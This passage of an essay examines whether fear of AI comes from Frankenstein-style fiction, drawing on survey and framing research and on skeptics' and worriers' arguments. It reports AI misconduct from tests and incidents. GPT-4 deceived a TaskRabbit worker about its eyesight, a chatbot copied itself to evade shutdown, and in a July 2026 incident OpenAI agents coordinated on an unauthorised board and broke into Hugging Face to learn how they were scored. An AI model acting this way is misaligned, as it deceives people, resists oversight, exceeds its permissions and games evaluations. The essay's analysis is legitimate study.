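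But the Turks did not fit the pattern. They were nearly as welcoming to robots as the Koreans, though only 11% of them knew Astro Boy, the friendly robot of Japanese comics and cartoons, compared with 91% of the Koreans and 66% of the Americans. Across the whole sample, knowing Astro Boy was only weakly linked to wanting a robot at home, and religious affiliation was not linked to the designs people preferred. Lee and Šabanović concluded that neither media exposure nor religion fully explained the national differences. They thought local habits mattered more, such as who does the housework and how people show respect to their elders.

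They also warned that a survey like theirs cannot isolate causes. The Americans' gloomy view of robots in the media is ambiguous, since people who already dislike robots may remember the Terminator more easily. Governments and companies also differ between countries. Lee and Šabanović cite research that attributes Japan's warm image of robots to deliberate promotion by the state, industry and universities, which would mean that the image did not come from old beliefs.

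### Films and frightening pictures

Comparing individuals within one country avoids some of these problems. In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, a preliminary study connected with a film event in London, people who had seen more robot films had more positive attitudes to robots. Sympathetic films such as *Wall-E*, *Moon* and *Bicentennial Man* (which comes from an Asimov story) seemed to help. This is the opposite of what the diagnosis predicts, although people who already like robots presumably watch more films about them.

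An experiment can deal with that objection by randomly assigning what people see. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, ran one in March 2020 with 1,936 American adults. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also saw pictures of the Terminator and of Ultron, the murderous AI from a Marvel film, while others saw voice assistants, friendly-looking robots or no pictures. Separately, some read that AI could improve lives and solve many problems, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", and some read both or neither. Communication researchers call the gloomy message the "Pandora's box" or "Frankenstein's monster" frame. Obozintsev found that it was one of the two most common frames in a sample of American news about AI, although most of the coverage was positive.

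Participants then said how far they supported developing AI, funding it publicly or banning it, which gave each person a score from 0 to 4. The pictures made no reliable difference on their own. The gloomy sentence lowered support from 2.50 to 2.41, a difference that could be due to chance, but people who read it were significantly less supportive than those who read the hopeful one (2.59). Support was lowest (2.22) among people who got the gloomy sentence with the killer robots and highest (2.70) among those who got the hopeful sentence with Alexa and Siri.

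So a frightening picture seems to reinforce a frightening claim but to have little effect alone. Most Americans probably already knew the Terminator long before March 2020, however, and one more glimpse could hardly add much. The experiment therefore measures only the effect of a reminder. It can't show whether decades of such films made the country more fearful, and nobody can randomly assign people to a childhood without them.

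Researchers have given less attention to the prediction that reasons will have little effect. Bingaman's sentences were bare assertions beginning "Some say", so they did not test how people respond to an argument. Bartneck and his colleagues found that people who had played with an Aibo were less negative than people who had not, and that attitudes improved with the amount of play. If the contact caused the change, experience reduces the fear fairly easily. But these people were all members of Aibo communities, and the keenest members may simply have played the most.

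### What people say about the films

Asking people for their reasons is less rigorous, but it shows how they use the stories. Good Authority published an analysis of American opposition to autonomous weapons, which activists often call killer robots. In an open-ended survey, few people mentioned science fiction as a reason for their opposition. They objected on moral and tactical grounds to letting machines decide whom to kill, and the analysts concluded that the opposition came mostly from fears about the weapons themselves. However, people do not always know where their opinions come from, and someone who doesn't mention the Terminator may still have it in mind.

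In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) separated what people can imagine from what they expect, a distinction most surveys don't make. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them in technical fields, half in 2021 and 2022 and half in 2024 and 2025, after the arrival of generative AI. When asked for a very bad future, however unlikely, the students readily described one. Many named *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*, and about a third used a title as shorthand and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest. Their good futures were short and vague. They mentioned better healthcare and more security, but gave few details and had hardly any films to draw on.

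The students tended to say that milder versions of the problems in the films could be real, but they did not usually take the films as forecasts. This influence is more modest than the one McCauley described, and it seems more believable. The films had given the students a detailed picture of disaster, which the students then made some effort to discount. The interviews covered only sixty students in one city, so they cannot show how common this is. There was also no comparison group that had grown up with stories about cheerful robots, so it is unclear how much the films changed the students' expectations.

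The influence may also run mostly from fear to stories. Szollosy (2016), in *Freud, Frankenstein and our fear of robots*, discusses Asimov's term but treats robot monsters as projections, in the psychoanalytic sense of unwanted parts of ourselves that we imagine in something else. In his view, people already fear that science and reason are making them cold and mechanical, and they project that fear onto the Terminator. On this account, the monsters are popular because the anxiety came first, and it would remain if studios stopped making films about them. It is hard to see what survey answer would count against this theory. But both it and the simpler theory that stories cause the fear predict that frightened people and frightening films will occur together, so finding them together cannot show which produced the other.

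## The term as a reply to warnings about AI, and the answers, 2014 to 2026

Even if someone proved that films had made people afraid of intelligent machines, the machines might still be dangerous. Yet people who doubt that AI could escape human control often answer warnings by bringing up the old stories. Their reasoning, the reflex argument, is roughly that Shelley's novel and its many descendants gave people a plot in which a created mind turns on its maker, and that people fit each new machine to it, whatever the machine does. On this view, warnings about AI repeat the old plot, and a sensible person can discount them.

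To "discount" the warnings here could mean rejecting them as false, which is the strong form of the argument. It could also mean, more modestly, judging only that their language goes further than the evidence supports and that someone should go back and check what the machine did. A person who is very worried about AI could consistently accept the modest form.

Few of the people who argue this way use Asimov's term. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy collected more than two dozen dismissive labels for people who warn about AI, including "technopanic", "Terminator-like fantasies" and "mental masturbation". "Frankenstein complex" is on the list, but his only source for it is McCauley's 2007 paper, which was about the public's fear of robots. The better-known skeptics mention the monster, the films, or neither.

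### Winfield, Brooks and Falk

In *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster* (2014), Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, wrote that "doomsayers" are wrong to expect ever-cleverer machines to overwhelm humanity, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) summarises his argument, which had little to do with Frankenstein: the catastrophe depends on a long chain of ifs, and people should be prepared for it but not obsessed by it. In a follow-up, *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014), Winfield compared the worry to a fear of faster-than-light travel. People who hear enough nightmares about its misuse, he argued, will want to ban the research and forget about climate change, although nobody has shown that such travel is likely.

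Rodney Brooks, whose former company made the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, came closer to the strong form. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he remarked that the fear of malevolent AI was "not a new fear" and had appeared in films since *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He called worrying about it "pure fear mongering". But the remark about films takes up only one paragraph, which begins "By the way", and the rest of the article makes technical claims. Brooks argued that a Roomba does not know that humans or houses exist, and that machine learning can sort pictures of cats without giving a machine any intentions. He thought that malevolent AI was probably centuries away, and that it would take spectacular luck to produce an AI with "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years.

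Winfield and Brooks both gave reasons that would be just as strong or weak if nobody had ever written *Frankenstein*. This is to their credit, but it also means that the old story adds very little to their case. If the technical forecast fails, as Brooks's has, showing that the fear is old does not make the conclusion right.

Michael Falk, who teaches eighteenth-century literature, made more use of the story. In *Artificial Stupidity*, Falk (2020) says that "Frankenstein Syndrome", which he defines as the fear that AI will become superhuman and escape human control, dominates public debate. His term is close to Asimov's, but his definition leaves out "unreasoning". He reads Shelley's creature as the first modern superintelligence because it goes from total ignorance to outwitting Victor in a short time. He accepts that superintelligence is possible, but complains that the fear of it distracts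 people from stupid machines, which already exist.

Falk takes his account of stupidity from Kant, who distinguished lacking the concepts one needs, which learning will cure, from having them and applying them in the wrong place. He thinks AI has the second fault, which is a kind of bad judgement. His example is GoogLeNet, an image-recognition program from 2014 that classified over 93% of unfamiliar pictures correctly but would confidently put any picture at all into one of its thousand categories. He finds the same fault in Talus, the iron man in Edmund Spenser's poem *The Faerie Queene*, who thrashes lawbreakers on behalf of a knight. Talus always obeys, but the knight grows lazy and lets him commit brutalities that the knight would not commit himself.

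This version of the reflex argument is modest and fairly persuasive. But Falk's evidence that the fear dominates includes the box office of Marvel's superhero films, and people can enjoy watching a murderous AI without expecting to encounter one in real life.

### Two anecdotes and their prompts

The best recent case is science writer Amanda Gefter's essay in Quanta Magazine, *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, which the magazine corrected on 14 April 2026. Gefter mentions neither Frankenstein nor Asimov. She checks two frightening anecdotes about chatbots against the instructions that researchers had given.

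The historian Yuval Noah Harari had told the first story on two talk shows and in *The New York Times*. OpenAI's model GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. In Harari's version, it went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve the puzzle. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

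According to transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human and that it already had a TaskRabbit account. They gave it a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and they dealt with the site on its behalf. When it lost the thread halfway through, they reminded it that it could not solve captchas but the worker could. Harari had not made his version up. It closely followed OpenAI's own "system card", the document in which a company describes a model's training and failures, and the card left out the prompts. Gefter suspects that companies don't mind such stories, because a frightening product sounds like a powerful one. (She tried to ask Harari about it, failed the captcha on his website and hired a TaskRabbit worker, who phoned to make sure that she wasn't an AI.)

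Most of the scheming in the anecdote is absent from the transcripts, but the lie is there. In her account, nobody told GPT-4 to claim bad eyesight. She explains that chatbots produce likely-sounding text, and that poor sight is a likely reason for a woman named Mary Brown to need help with a captcha. That may well be how the excuse arose, but it still fooled the worker.

The second anecdote comes from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI. In a lecture in July 2025, he said that a chatbot had learned that researchers were going to replace it and had copied itself to another server. "This thing really doesn't want to be shut down," he said. Gefter read the transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs and that nothing else mattered. They then showed it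 an email saying that the company no longer wanted to advance renewable energy and was therefore shutting the chatbot down. The email also explained how the chatbot could copy itself. Gefter concludes that a human had told the chatbot to care.

She and Hinton may not have been discussing the same test. He told her that he had relied on a paragraph in the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4, and she does not show that this paragraph describes the experiment she quotes. A bigger problem with her conclusion is that the instructions told the chatbot to care about renewable energy and did not mention survival. The chatbot got from renewable energy to survival by itself, with a heavy hint from the email.

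Hinton more or less predicted this in his reply to Gefter, where he said that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The agent then pursues survival as an instrumental subgoal, because it helps with something else. The transcripts count against another claim from his lecture, that chatbots "want to survive like we do", but they fit his reply rather well. They are still weak support for it, because the researchers insisted on one goal above everything else and practically supplied the means.

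Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Gefter that Hinton's argument was about thirty years old and rested on a false picture of intelligence. If someone asks her for coffee, she does not start accumulating the world's resources or making sure nobody can stop her. She thinks people credit chatbots with a survival instinct because chatbots use language so well; nobody worries that Sora, which generates videos, will resist being switched off.

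The coffee example shows that an intelligent agent need not put a goal above everything else, since people who fetch coffee also want to keep their friends and stay out of prison. The chatbot in the Apollo test was told in its prompt to disregard all such concerns, so the example is weak evidence of what an agent does under that kind of instruction. But it does give a reason to doubt the word "any" in Hinton's reply.

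Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, objects on different grounds. In his view, caring about anything starts with having a body that could fall apart. A living cell must take in matter to rebuild itself but shut the world out to stay separate, and it is always adjusting between the two. Food is good for it and poison is bad because its existence is at stake. A language model has nothing like this at stake, since a wrong answer does not damage it. Self-preservation therefore has to come before all other goals and can't be a subgoal. Di Paolo says a machine that really cared about existing would respond to a request to go to Mars with "That's too risky for me. You go," which would make it a poor servant.

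This seems a good reason to doubt that chatbots mind being switched off, but a weaker reason to expect that they will never act to prevent it. A chess program defends its king without minding anything. Hinton's argument depends only on behaviour of that sort, whereas Di Paolo's theory is about what it would take for the behaviour to matter to the machine.

Gefter concludes that there is no reason to fear AIs that develop a will to live and then trick or destroy people to avoid being shut down. "Unless, of course, we tell them to," she adds. That is a large exception, because people constantly give AI systems goals, and her two cases cannot show how forceful an instruction has to be before a model starts protecting its ability to carry it out. Her evidence supports the modest form of the reflex argument well, but her conclusion is closer to the strong form. Mitchell was more guarded, and said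 that AI systems with access to people's bank accounts could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

### From an old story to a false warning

The strong form fails at its last step, which infers from a warning's origin that it is false. This is the genetic fallacy, judging a belief by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. A man who believes his cellar stairs are rotten because he saw rotten stairs in a horror film may be right. But his belief gives nobody else a reason to avoid the stairs until someone has looked at them. The modest form relies only on this point, so it still holds. Bogert made the strong form's mistake when he called Susan Calvin's fear a complex, even while he granted that it had some justification.

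People who warn about AI do the same thing to skeptics. Yampolskiy attributes their doubts partly to salaries and stock options, optimism bias and a reluctance to feel superseded, and he compares the industry to tobacco companies. Some of this is probably true of some skeptics, but it does not answer Mitchell's point about the coffee.

An old fear can rest on an argument rather than a story. The essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* calls the fear of evil, ultra-intelligent machines "an old fear" and traces it to the 1960s and the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one. The argument may be wrong, but being sixty years old doesn't make it more likely to be wrong.

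Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most insistent people to warn about AI, agrees with the skeptics that stories are a poor guide to it. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) complains that when he brings up advanced AI, people ask whether he means something like *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He writes that nobody believes the films are prophecies, but people treat them like historical cases from another planet. A writer has to choose one detailed sequence of events, while a forecaster has to spread the odds over many possibilities. Yudkowsky shows how poorly forecasting suits fiction by imagining a hero who is armed with a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%. Writers also avoid some outcomes altogether. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that films don't show humankind suddenly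 going extinct, because it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

His rule also applies to comforting stories, including Asimov's, and it rules out Talus as evidence, although Falk says that "a literary disease requires a literary cure". GoogLeNet's mistakes are better evidence because they happened. Skeptics who bring up films to dismiss them also frame the question around films. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* quotes an expert report on life in 2030: "Unlike in the movies, there is no race of superhuman robots" on the way. This tells a reader only that one of many possible plots is unlikely.

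Another reply is that the warnings do not fit the Frankenstein plot. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni wrote that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the risk "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness". The risk, they wrote, is that people may give badly specified objectives to a system more intelligent than they are and be unable to undo the result. They credited this point to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who made it in 1960. Shelley's creature hates Victor and Capek's robots want to be masters, but a system with a badly specified objective need not have feelings about anyone. Most of what Brooks said about malevolence therefore does not address the warning, though his doubts about how capable AI would become do.

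Mitchell offered Gefter a different origin for this picture, citing the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. He thinks people who imagine a machine pursuing a single goal whatever the consequences are really picturing a big corporation. He could be right, but some corporations have done a lot of damage without hating anybody, so this origin would make the worry more credible.

Finally, the reflex argument works best against people who know about AI mainly from stories. In 2014 Brooks could say that many of those speculating about malevolent AI were "in tech but not AI", but that is much harder to say now. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report in Axios that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. These employees presumably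 know the stories too, but they have also seen the models. Gefter's suspicion that frightening stories are good advertising fits a system card better than staff who say a product should perhaps never go on sale. Still, who gives a warning is also a fact about its origin. The employees' jobs make their evidence worth examining, but outsiders cannot examine much of it while the models remain unreleased.

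### The break-in of July 2026

Three months after the correction to Gefter's essay, an incident tested several of these arguments. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which it had meant to keep its AI agents isolated from one another, but hundreds of them coordinated over several days to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the research organisation METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, found that the agents had organised on an unauthorised message board. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

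The agents broke into another company's systems, apparently to find out how their work would be marked. They did not resent OpenAI or try to free themselves, so the incident does not fit the plot of the old films. It fits the reply by Dafoe and Russell much better, since the trouble came from capable agents pursuing an objective in a way its designers had not intended. It also fits Hinton's argument, with knowledge of the scoring in place of survival as the subgoal. Falk was partly right too, because the agents showed plenty of understanding and terrible judgement. AI agents had far surpassed Brooks's lizard after twelve years.

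Gefter would presumably reply that people had set the agents to work on hacking in the first place. That is fair, and one incident in a test designed to bring out hacking skills does not show that AI will escape control with catastrophic results. But she looked for the human instructions behind frightening behaviour, and they explain less of it here than in her two anecdotes. Nobody had given these agents the plan, as the researchers had in the TaskRabbit case, and the agents arranged the message board themselves.

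The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that if someone had posted the same events as fiction on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, readers would have dismissed the story as "too on the nose". He is not a neutral witness, since he has been warning about AI for years and was plainly struck by how well the report matched earlier predictions. Still, the resemblance to fiction is a problem for the reflex argument, because anyone who used it as a reason to dismiss the account would have dismissed a true one.

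### Stories as advice and as training data

Some writers now use *Frankenstein* for advice on what to do about AI. Luzzi (2026) argued in Time, in *AI’s Frankenstein Moment*, that the novel can help people understand and address AI. Two other opinion pieces draw their advice from the reading Langdon Winner made familiar, in which Victor's fault is abandoning his creature. Patricca (2026) writes in *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster* that "We are Victor now." The Star's *Can AI developers avoid Frankenstein’s fateful mistake?* (2025) puts the decisive choice after creation, between looking after a technology and abdicating responsibility for it.

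Yudkowsky's objection is weaker here, because a story can illustrate a duty without predicting anything. But the advice leaves out the episode in the Orkneys, where Victor must decide whether to make a second creature. AI companies face that decision with every new model, and promising to take good care of the model does not settle whether they should build it.

Engineers can now also use stories to train language models, which learn from text. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that training older Claude models on stories about well-behaved AIs improved the models' conduct. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did practice in advising people on ethical dilemmas. Asimov and McCauley had worried about how robot stories affect human readers. The Anthropic result gives some reason to ask what models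 pick up from two centuries of fiction in which the created mind turns on its maker. It does not show that such fiction makes models worse, since good examples could improve a model's behaviour even if the bad ones had never affected it.
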